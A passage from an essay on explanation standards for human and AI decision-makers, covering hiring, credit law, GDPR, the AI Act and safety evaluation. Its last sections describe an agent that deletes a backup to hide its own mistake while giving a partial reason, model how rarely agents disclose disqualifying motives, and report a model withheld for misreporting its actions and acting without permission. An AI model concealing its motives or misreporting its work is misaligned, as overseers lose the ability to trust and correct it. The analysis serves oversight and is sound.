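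This remedy works well for precise rules. If the bank announces a threshold of 700 and every decision conforms to it, race cannot have changed any outcome, whatever happened inside the algorithm. "Too little relevant experience" is a vaguer rule. The company could reject one applicant for having led a team for only one year and invite another because of six years in warehouses. Since no two careers are the same, an auditor might accept both justifications, even though a prejudice against certain names could have determined which argument the system made. Muralidharan and Savulescu expect that a justification of a wrong decision will usually contain a mistake that an expert can spot. In hiring, though, there are often reasonable arguments both for inviting an applicant and for rejecting them.

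Their proposal also assumes that a person assesses the argument before deciding. This is a reasonable way to use AI in medicine, and a good argument may well be more useful to Dave's doctor than a true account of the algorithm. But the proposal offers less protection when the model's recommendation takes effect automatically or when the person approves whatever the model recommends.

### Privacy, copies and sanctions

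People, unlike models, have a right to keep parts of their minds private, however well either explains itself. An employer who suspected a recruiter of prejudice might learn a lot from her diary or private messages, and perhaps one day from a brain scan, but most of us would forbid this even if it worked. The modest explanations we accept from people are therefore poor evidence of how much explanation a decision needs, because we have already ruled out more intrusive ways of finding out.

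Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people ask too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. Some probably do, but others could know that the recruiter has little insight into her own decisions and still not demand more from her, out of respect for her privacy. There is no comparable reason not to inspect a model's activations. A résumé in the prompt may contain private information, and a developer may have trade secrets, but careful rules about who may inspect the model can protect both.

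Zerilli and colleagues treat the number of people affected as one more sign that the stakes are high, but copying a model can also make its errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose ten companies each have a recruiter with an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. The chance that all ten do so is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, and it has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes it always reject people like this applicant, the chance of ten wrongful rejections is 5%. The expected number of wrongful rejections is 0.5 in both cases, but with ten independent recruiters, an applicant wrongly rejected by one company can nearly always find another that doesn't make the same mistake.

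Real recruiters are not fully independent, because they share prejudices and read the same hiring advice, so the true contrast with copies of one model is smaller. Copying also has benefits. Testing one copy provides evidence about all the others with the same version and instructions, and a single repair can reach every company. These are reasons to inspect a widely used model more closely, because each hour of inspection protects more people.

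The remaining difference is sanctions. A recruiter who lies about her reasons can lose her job, which gives her a motive to be honest and careful. That threat also gives force to the criticism on which mindshaping depends. Nobody can threaten a model in the same way, though its developer can retrain or withdraw it. The natural response is to hold the company responsible. Verfassungsblog uses similar reasoning to defend the existing human standard of explanation for public agencies. An agency that has to explain its decision in ordinary language remains fully responsible for it, however it reached the decision, and cannot shift the blame to an algorithm.

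This is a good reason not to replace ordinary reasons with technical documents, but it doesn't mean the agency should accept the reasons the model gives. If the agency has to answer for the decision, it needs to know whether those reasons are true. A company that faces a penalty for discrimination has a similar interest in testing its model, if it can't escape the penalty by saying it never checked. The rejected applicant might then get the same kind of letter as before, while the company demands much more from the model than it did from the recruiter.

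### Where a higher standard applies

Only the argument from privacy applies to every AI system, but it is weak. It removes a reason to ask less of machines without showing that there is anything worth finding out. Since models are also easy to test, the argument supports a modest general rule that whoever uses a model should allow tests and inspection when these take little effort. That rule may be enough for a spam filter.

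Hill concludes more broadly that AI in general should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. His reasons support this for systems that can cause serious harm in ways nobody has anticipated, but not for a spam filter, which can do little harm even though its hidden processes may be as strange as any other program's. The higher standard becomes less necessary as tests accumulate on a version that stays in use, and more necessary again when the developer replaces that version.

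The other arguments apply more narrowly. Duties of consideration matter when someone has a claim to a fair hearing, as applicants, patients and defendants do. Copying matters when many companies or agencies rely on the same model, and sanctions matter when no identifiable person or institution answers for the decision. Peters's objection matters when people plan their future around an explanation. If the explanation is that an applicant needs three years as team leader before reapplying, the company should make sure that the requirement will still be three years when the applicant returns.

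## What people demand of human and machine decision-makers

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that the public asks too much of machines because it overestimates how transparent people are. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested both parts of this suspicion on paid online participants in *The Human Black-Box* (2022). *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports three experiments on the demand for transparency, each with about 200 people.

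In one of these, participants read about a company that screens applicants by recorded video interview. For half of them a recruiter evaluated the videos, and for the other half an algorithm did. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the decision-maker should have to explain exactly what information it considered and exactly how it weighted that information. A third statement, which counted in reverse, was that it need not explain exactly how it reached the result. The average demand was 5.66 for the algorithm and 4.73 for the recruiter. To express the size of such a difference, psychologists divide it by the typical spread of individual answers, here about 1.27 points:

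*d* = (5.66 − 4.73) / 1.27 ≈ 0.73

A random person from the algorithm group would demand more than a random person from the recruiter group about 70% of the time (*d* = 0.73). The difference was smaller for a judge assessing whether a car thief would reoffend (*d* = 0.59) and for a radiologist reading scans (*d* = 0.36).

People therefore hold a mild double standard. The average demand on human decision-makers was well above the midpoint of 4 in every case, so participants wanted recruiters to explain themselves too. None of the statements was about explanation by mechanism. An honest recruiter could partly explain what she considered and how much it counted, since Morris and colleagues found that people report such weights fairly well under good conditions.

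### Feeling that one understands a recruiter

Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask less of recruiters partly because they believe they already understand how recruiters decide. To find out whether this belief is inflated, they borrowed a task from research on everyday objects, which had found that people think they understand how a device works until they have to explain it. In three further experiments with about 400 people each, some participants rated their understanding straight away. Others first had to explain the decision process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know a step. The average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were as follows:

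| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain decisions lowered confidence about both people and algorithms, but by roughly a point more for people. The difference was modest, accounting for 2 to 3% of the variation in ratings. In hiring, the recruiter's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.77 points to 0.80, so nearly half of it remained unexplained.

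People may still understand recruiters better than algorithms despite these results, since nobody compared the participants' explanations with how recruiters actually decide. The task may also have changed what participants took the question to mean. Someone who says she understands how a recruiter judges a video may at first mean that she could guess the reasons. After having to list every step, she may think the question is about the steps, so her first rating could have been about right. A better test would compare how well people predict which applicants a recruiter and an algorithm would reject.

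The evidence on where the illusion comes from is stronger. Bonezzi and colleagues propose that people work out how others decide by projecting their own thinking onto them, and do this less with algorithms, which seem less like them. They told half of 400 participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told the rest that ordinary people are bad at it. Among those told that people are good at it, trying to explain a judge's method lowered the rating by 1.38 points, compared with 0.72 for an algorithm. Among the others, the drops were 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence in one's own judgment evidently carried over to the judge but not to the algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist had a much smaller illusion about the radiologist,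 but their illusion about the algorithm hardly changed.

Projection can also make people trust human decision-makers less. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone inclined to prefer applicants of his own background may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust her less. But this suspicion may have little effect. *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, a University of California dissertation, also found that consumers see people as more transparent than algorithms. In four studies with 3,121 participants, it found that people acknowledge human bias but disregard it. Some of the leniency towards recruiters therefore exists even though people know about their faults.

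### Accuracy or explanation

Many people would give up an explanation for a better decision. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants first rated how important it was that an AI system's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, even if the system was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. In an experiment on five uses, including hiring, explanations mattered more to participants when the stakes were high and when the system was allocating something scarce. Explanations mattered almost as much for a system that was right 90% of the time as for one that was right 60%.

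Two of the studies then asked participants to move a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which they had most wanted explanations.

The slider makes the first result unsurprising, because a system that is not at all accurate is useless however well one can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have inflated its appeal. Stakes had a tiny effect (*d* = 0.06) in the larger of the two studies, in which 1,344 people each saw only one level of stakes and scarcity. This is weak evidence that people sacrifice explanations most readily where they need them most.

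van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, offered a more realistic choice and much more time to think. Two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 members each, spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. The jurors then voted for one of three systems:

| Use | Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
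|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Screening job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The jurors' reasons suggest that this pattern depends on what the person could do with the explanation. High stakes alone cannot account for it, because a stroke and a criminal charge are both serious. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came up in. In the other two cases, jurors thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help others find bias in the system. With only 36 jurors, the exact shares mean little. In the hiring case, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle option, while those in Manchester split evenly among the three options.

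### What people would do with an explanation

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, and asked what they wanted explanations for. Participants wanted them to challenge a decision, learn what to do differently, or expose discrimination. Some also thought that an explanation shows respect. Participants saw no need for one when the reason was obvious, as with a fine for running a red light, or when they would not ask a person for one in the same situation.

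Participants often wanted an explanation only as a means to something else. One American participant would accept an unexplained credit score if they could appeal it and discuss it with someone. Others wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria. The warehouse applicant, for example, might promise to learn quickly and offer to work a trial month. A recruiter with no insight into her own mind could still give the applicant that chance, but a perfectly faithful explanation would not.

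Those who use a system may want explanations less than those it decides about. British participants in the workshops expected a company to care about accuracy and an applicant to care about the explanation. An experiment by Alex Chan suggests that users may also avoid explanations so as not to find out that their profit depends on discrimination. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* describes how online participants acted as loan officers and chose whether to see an AI system's prediction and its explanation. Some received a fixed bonus, while others received one only if the borrower repaid. The second group looked at predictions more often but avoided explanations. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that this gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic information. A company's lack of interest in why its model rejects people is therefore poor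 evidence that an explanation would reveal nothing important.

### When the explanation is fluent

Most of these participants were thinking of algorithms that give no explanation unless someone adds one. A language model gives reasons as fluently as a recruiter does, so people might accept its decisions more readily, whether or not the reasons are true.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on school-leavers, with 25 in each of five groups. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 were right. The answers were to science and mathematics problems too hard for the participants to solve, and half were right. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the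 answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

Participants who saw an argument for the answer accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 61% in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade without informing, but their data only weakly support this. Their figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 58%, which could easily be chance in groups this small. They also say that only seeing arguments both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet the group that saw the chain of thought judged just as many answers correctly as the group that saw both sides, 60.4%, compared with 53.8% with no explanation. The one advantage of the two-sided arguments was that participants accepted fewer wrong answers, about 47%.

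*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found clearer signs of harm. Participants who saw only an AI system's predictions relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones. Persuasive explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. The explanations did not make decisions more accurate on average, and fewer participants outperformed the system.

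These experiments are about wrong answers, not unfaithful explanations. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model can explain a wrong prediction faithfully. The applicant has more to fear from an unfaithful explanation, but there is less evidence about how people respond to those. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users rated answers just as trustworthy with unfaithful explanations as with genuine ones when they saw each on its own, as an applicant normally would.

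None of this shows whether people demand less transparency once a model has given an explanation. The closest evidence is in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, by Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, which found that people who believed they could look up an explanation of an algorithm felt that they understood it, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. If people are lenient towards recruiters because they feel they understand them, they should become as lenient towards fluent models. Expectations may matter too. In a dating-site experiment reported by Penn State, users' need for an explanation depended on whether the site had met their expectations, so people may not question a biased rejection that doesn't surprise them.

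However, people would not knowingly accept an explanation that is merely plausible. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI that reasons as people do, includes a survey about self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Over half of the participants rated truthful explanations of the system's actual decision process as essential or very desirable. But people cannot tell from an explanation whether it is truthful.

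### Whether an illusion discredits the demand

Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that holding algorithms to a higher standard may be unwarranted, since people only imagine that they understand human decision-makers better. Experiments on how people judge cannot show which standard is right, so this conclusion depends on further assumptions, all of which are doubtful.

Bonezzi and colleagues did not show that the illusion causes the demand. They measured the two in different groups of people and did not test whether losing the illusion changes the demand. They came closest in an experiment on trust, in which 300 people imagined that a company had rejected them after a video interview. Participants trusted a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's by about 1.2 points out of 7. The difference in how well they felt they understood the two statistically accounted for only 0.44 of those points,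 and this was a correlation. People may have other reasons to trust a human expert. The science writer Emma Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*, mentions the long and competitive path to becoming a judge, which is some evidence of sound judgment even if the judge explains nothing. People could come to trust an algorithm in a similar way if it had a good record.

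The argument also depends on the lower of the two standards being the right one. If people lost the illusion and started to treat recruiters and algorithms alike, they could either lower their demand on the algorithm from 5.66 to 4.73 or raise their demand on the recruiter from 4.73 to 5.66. The second response fits the mistake better, because people had misjudged how well they understood recruiters. Learning this gives them a reason to ask recruiters for more, but no new information about algorithms. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people judged human decision-makers more harshly after researchers had prompted them to think about AI ones. Harsher judgment isn't the same as a demand for explanations, but it suggests that the standard for humans can move too.

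A demand that began with a mistake can still be justified. Someone who locks his door because he wrongly thinks his neighbour is a burglar may live on a street with real burglars. The arguments from unfamiliar dangers, copying and duties of consideration do not depend on the belief that recruiters are easy to understand, so showing that belief to be false does not affect their strength.

The same caution applies to findings that support asking less of machines. The jurors' votes on strokes do not prove that hospitals owe patients no explanation, just as the demand for explanations from hiring algorithms does not prove that companies owe them to applicants. Such studies are more useful for learning what people hope to do with an explanation, because we can then check whether the explanation lets them do it.

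## What the law requires of officials and of machines

Courts and legislators usually accept a partial explanation from people who make decisions, and sometimes require none. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reviews the American rules and finds that they vary greatly. A judge can grant or refuse a hearing with little or no explanation, but must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. A government agency must publicly explain a new policy, but when it applies the policy to one person, a court will usually presume that it decided correctly and ask only whether the decision was arbitrary.

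Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, even if its verdict sends someone to prison for life. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications. Jurors who had to answer to the public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones, and allowing challenges to their reasoning would weaken confidence in trials and overload the courts. The first justification does not apply to a program, which does not fear public disapproval.

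A decision-maker generally has to explain a decision only if it affects someone else, an explanation would be of some use, and there is some reason to suspect an error. A rejected job applicant easily meets the first two conditions but often fails the third, because one rejection rarely looks suspicious. In most American discrimination cases, the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to answer. In employment cases, statistics showing that an employer disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough. Applicants usually can't produce such statistics about a company's model, though the company could do so in an afternoon.

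### What a court reviews

When officials do give reasons, judges seldom ask whether those were their real reasons. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), agents at the Kansas City stockyards had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he set the maximum rates they could charge, including how much of the record he had read. The Supreme Court held that he should not have been questioned, because courts may no more probe an official's mental processes than a judge's. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), it held that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend it later with a better reason.

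Under these rules, a court asks for reasons and checks whether they are lawful and whether the record supports them. It treats them mainly as a justification for the decision. If a public employer's recruiter rejected the warehouse applicant for "too little relevant experience", a court would look at the advertisement and the résumé, and the two missing years would support the recruiter's reason.

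Courts make an exception for pretexts. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that he had set out to add the question before he looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. A false reason can therefore defeat a decision, but the challengers in that case had unusually full records, which few recruiters leave. The reluctance to question officials about their thinking also protects their independence, but that is not a reason to refuse to test a model.

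### One rule for loan officers and credit models

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, at least if the applicant asks, whether a person or a program made the decision. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, which means they must come from the parts of the file the loan officer reviewed or, if a scoring system decided, from the factors it scored.

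The commentary accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons in a score. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed and cites the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below their average. In an invented case with a pass mark of 75, the points might be:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 12 | 25 | 13 |
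| Time in current job | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Income | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 14 | none |

The lender would cite the applicant's payment history and time in their current job. It does not have to explain why a short time in a job counts against them. The applicant receives reasons in ordinary words, but the lender has to work them out from the mechanism that produced the decision.

A lender can easily give specific reasons for denying credit when the score is a sum of points. A language model has no list of points, so a lender that used one would have to estimate from its decisions how much each factor counted, or change the application and run it again to see whether the decision changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms must give the same specific reasons as other lenders, and that an opaque model does not excuse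 them. The agency can withdraw this guidance if its policy changes, but the duty would remain, because it comes from the statute, which makes no exception for complicated models.

As written, the rule requires no more of machines than of people, but in practice it is stricter for machines because their stated reasons are easier to test. It covers only credit, so it does not help the warehouse applicant.

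### Ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has specific rules for automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of online credit applications and online recruiting without human intervention. Exceptions include cases where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

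In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

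An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, even though the company had added nothing to its explanation. CK challenged the refusal, and the next court appointed an expert. He wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

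The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. According to guidelines the Court cited, a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it may not use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse an explanation. For a credit profile, the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

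An invented formula shows why this can be more useful. Suppose the company approves anyone whose score *s* is at least 0.5, where

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.8*a* − 1.2*b* + 0.4*c*))

and CK's values are *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. The expression in brackets is then −1.2, and her score is about 0.23. Few customers could get anything from this. If *b* is the number of times she moved house in the past year, however, the company can tell her that she would have passed with one move instead of two. In that case the bracket is 0 and the score exactly 0.5. She can now point out that one of the moves never happened.

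The Court describes a right to an explanation of how the "mechanism" works and of its result, but it requires a summary of the mechanism in terms of the customer's own data. This requirement is close to Vaassen's causal standard of transparency. The words "actually applied" are the most important part of the ruling, because they exclude explanations that are merely plausible.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether the explanation she received was true. The Austrian court had warned that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false information unnoticed. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or say directly how customers should verify an explanation. In disputes over trade secrecy, however, someone outside the company can examine the information, because the company must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs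 the interests on both sides. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

If a language model rejects the warehouse applicant without human involvement, the company should check whether the model's explanation, "too little relevant experience", is true before passing it on. Suppose the model invites the applicant in 2 of 100 runs with the original résumé, in 91 with three years as team leader, and in 3 with a different name. The company could then say that experience decided the case. If the different name produced 60 invitations, the explanation would not describe the principles actually applied, even if the extra two years would also have helped.

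These provisions require more of machines than of people, because they do not give the applicant the same right when a recruiter decides alone. A company cannot always avoid them by having a person approve the result. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter a contract.

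### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the right to explanation to many decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. Under Article 86, the person affected can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

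Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The law firm Cobalt notes that the annex includes systems for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. The article applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, so it matters most when the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply.

Suppose the model ranks the applicants and the recruiter reads the top twenty résumés before deciding. The company might have to tell the warehouse applicant that a model ranked the application 84th, that nobody read it, and that experience of leading a team was the main element in the ranking. This explanation gives reasons and describes how the company divided the work, but it does not include activations or weights. The description of the division of work may be more valuable than the reasons, because an applicant who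 knows that no person read the application can ask for someone to read it. A company whose recruiter works without AI does not have to give such an explanation under the Act, so this rule also requires more when a machine is involved.

It is harder to say whether applicants can use the right yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments did not change it, so on its face it has applied since August 2026.

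But the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not apply yet. A company could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The amended text does not settle the dispute. Under that text, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a company that kept an old hiring system unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Applicants who want an explanation now have a stronger claim under the GDPR, if the decision was automated.

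### What can be asked of each

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that, for now, AI systems should meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for people. A looser standard could let companies escape their duties by handing decisions to software. A stricter one might lead them to choose worse systems that are easier to explain. They think an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they do not think it has to describe a system's inner workings.

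They also propose a way to check the answers. A separate program states a simple rule for one decision, such as "rejected for having less than three years as team leader". An examiner makes small changes to the résumé and compares what the rule predicts with what the model does. If the two agree on 180 of 200 altered résumés, the rule is faithful in 90% of these cases, and a regulator could set a minimum. But the 20 disagreements could all be cases in which the examiner changed the name, and the average would not show this.

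Detecting such failures requires information that companies often avoid collecting. Leaving out ethnicity and gender does not solve the problem, as the tests on anonymised résumés showed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that the law must allow companies to collect protected characteristics for testing. The EU's 2026 amendments let companies that use AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but do not require them to do so.

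In one comparison of people and AI systems as decision-makers, people have the advantage that they can explain a decision afterwards without having prepared to, but their explanations may be inaccurate and they feel social pressure. AI systems can reproduce their decisions and feel no such pressure, but someone has to plan for explanations in advance by storing data and listing the terms an explanation may use.

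Language models have upset this comparison. Like people, they can explain a decision afterwards in any terms the listener likes, and the explanation may be inaccurate. They also respond to something like social pressure, as Wu's test of sycophancy showed. The remaining difference is that a company can reproduce a model's decisions if it kept the exact prompt, the settings and access to the same version. A legal duty to keep these would cost little and would help an applicant more than a longer letter. It would hold machines to a stricter standard than recruiters, whose decisions can't be reproduced this way.

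### The driver's story

The legal standard for people may be too generous. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, argue that lawyers instinctively accept human explanations and reject those of machines, although the two are more alike than they seem. In their example, a car hits a pedestrian in poor light. The human driver says that she was keeping a good lookout, mistook the pedestrian's flapping coat for a rubbish bag, and braked hard when she realised her mistake. For a self-driving car, investigators report that the system first classified the object as a plastic bag with a probability of 0.82, then, after more sensor data arrived, as a person with a probability of 0.91, and braked too late.

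The driver's account sounds certain, unlike the machine's report. But she may misremember her speed or what she was thinking, and a civil court will ask only whether her version is more likely than not to be true. Reed and colleagues call the certainty of human explanations false, and suggest that the main difference may be that the machine's explanation makes its uncertainty explicit. They want lawyers to accept explanations expressed as probabilities.

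The experiments on people support part of this. A driver can probably report what she noticed, but she is less likely to know why she mistook a coat for a bag. This does not mean courts should trust machines more, since they could instead trust drivers less. Courts can also check a driver's account against skid marks and witness testimony.

Reed and colleagues assumed that a person would have to turn the technical findings about a machine into a story. A language model writes the story itself, in the definite terms lawyers expect, and gives probabilities only when asked. If lawyers are too ready to believe such stories from people, they may be too ready to believe them from models. Cross-examination is a poor safeguard, because a model can answer each new question with another plausible sentence. A court that doubted the model's explanation for rejecting the warehouse applicant would do better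 to order the company to run the résumé through the model again under another name.

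## What an explanation must show for a safety decision

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system has to judge decisions the system has not made yet, unlike a court reviewing a job application that has already been rejected. For the developer, a true explanation of a past decision therefore matters only as evidence of what the system will do in the future. The developer can tolerate many vague explanations of harmless decisions, but one false explanation of a dangerous decision may lead it to release a system it should have withheld.

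Suppose a developer has built an agent to look after companies' computers. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email and a command line to carry out long tasks by itself. In a trial, it deleted an old backup without being told to. When the developer asked why, it answered that the disk was nearly full. This was true, but the backup also contained the only record of a mistake the agent had made the day before. If the agent was freeing up space, the developer can train it to ask first. If it was hiding the mistake, the developer should not release it, because such an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

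### Two agents and 10,000 decisions

An average faithfulness score is almost useless for telling these two possibilities apart. In a hypothetical trial, the developer somehow knows the real reasons for 10,000 decisions by each of two agents. Each agent made 20 dangerous decisions, for reasons that should rule out its release.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless decisions explained faithfully | 9,780 of 9,980 | 8,981 of 9,980 |
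| Dangerous decisions explained faithfully | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All decisions explained faithfully | 97.85% | 90.00% |

Let *d* be the share of decisions that are dangerous, *h* the share of harmless decisions with a faithful explanation, and *r* the share of dangerous decisions with one. The overall score is

*F* = (1 − *d*)*h* + *dr*

The first agent's score is 0.998 × 0.98 + 0.002 × 0.25 ≈ 0.9785. Because *d* is so small, *r* hardly affects the result. If the agent had concealed its reasons for all 20 dangerous decisions, its score would have fallen only from 97.85% to 97.80%.

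The first agent has the better score, but the second is much easier to supervise. At the same rates, a million decisions would include 2,000 dangerous ones, and the first agent would conceal its reasons for 1,500 of them, compared with 100 for the second. (The developer should release neither, but it would learn this sooner from the second.)

So the developer needs to know *r*. To measure *r*, the developer needs dangerous decisions whose real reasons it knows, and it will have few of those. Even the second agent's 19 out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate of only about 75%.

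### Explanations that predict as well as people's do

In 2022 Zerilli proposed a test for explanations that give reasons. They should let us predict a system's outputs from its inputs significantly better than chance, and at least as accurately as human decision-makers' explanations let us predict their decisions. He saw no basis for thinking that the reasons attributed to a trained system would predict its behaviour less well than people's reasons predict theirs.

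The agent's explanation would probably pass. Someone who believes the agent deletes backups when the disk is full will predict nearly all its deletions correctly, because few backups contain evidence of a mistake. They will be wrong only when the disk has plenty of room and the backup contains such evidence, and an ordinary sample may not include a case like that.

Zerilli had in mind explanations for the people a decision affects, and for that purpose an average is easier to defend. A developer could adapt his test by choosing the cases deliberately, for example by giving the agent incriminating and innocent backups on full and empty disks. The first agent in the table might then do badly, but the developer would have to suspect the motive before designing the cases. There is also no human benchmark, because nobody has put people's and models' explanations through the same prediction test.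 Even if models matched people on average, that would not show that an agent was safe.

### Disclosure of anything disqualifying

A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has to declare them, but she does not have to list everything else that might influence her. A similar rule could let an AI system omit any other reasons for its decision, provided that it reliably discloses any that would rule out using the system. Of all the standards, this one fits best with the idea that an explanation may be partial, because it prohibits only dangerous omissions.

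Under this standard the agent's silence becomes evidence, but how strong the evidence is depends on *r*. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability *p* that the agent has a disqualifying motive. It asks, and the agent discloses nothing. If agents never confess to motives they don't have, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

When *p* = 10%, the agent's silence lowers the developer's suspicion only to 7.7% if *r* = 25%, but to about 0.6% if *r* = 95%.

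It is hard to measure *r* for motives that a system might have an incentive to hide. The hint tests measure disclosure of a sentence in the prompt, which is a much easier case. Training does not obviously solve the problem, since the models that Cheah and colleagues trained to disclose one kind of influence barely improved on others. Developers can plant a hidden aim in a copy of the model and test whether the copy discloses it, but a planted aim may be easier or harder to disclose than one that arose by itself.

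A system's reports about its actions provide some indirect evidence of whether to trust its explanations, because the developer can check those reports against the logs. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. If a model misreports actions that can be checked, it would be rash to trust its account of why it took them.

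### Confirmation inside the network

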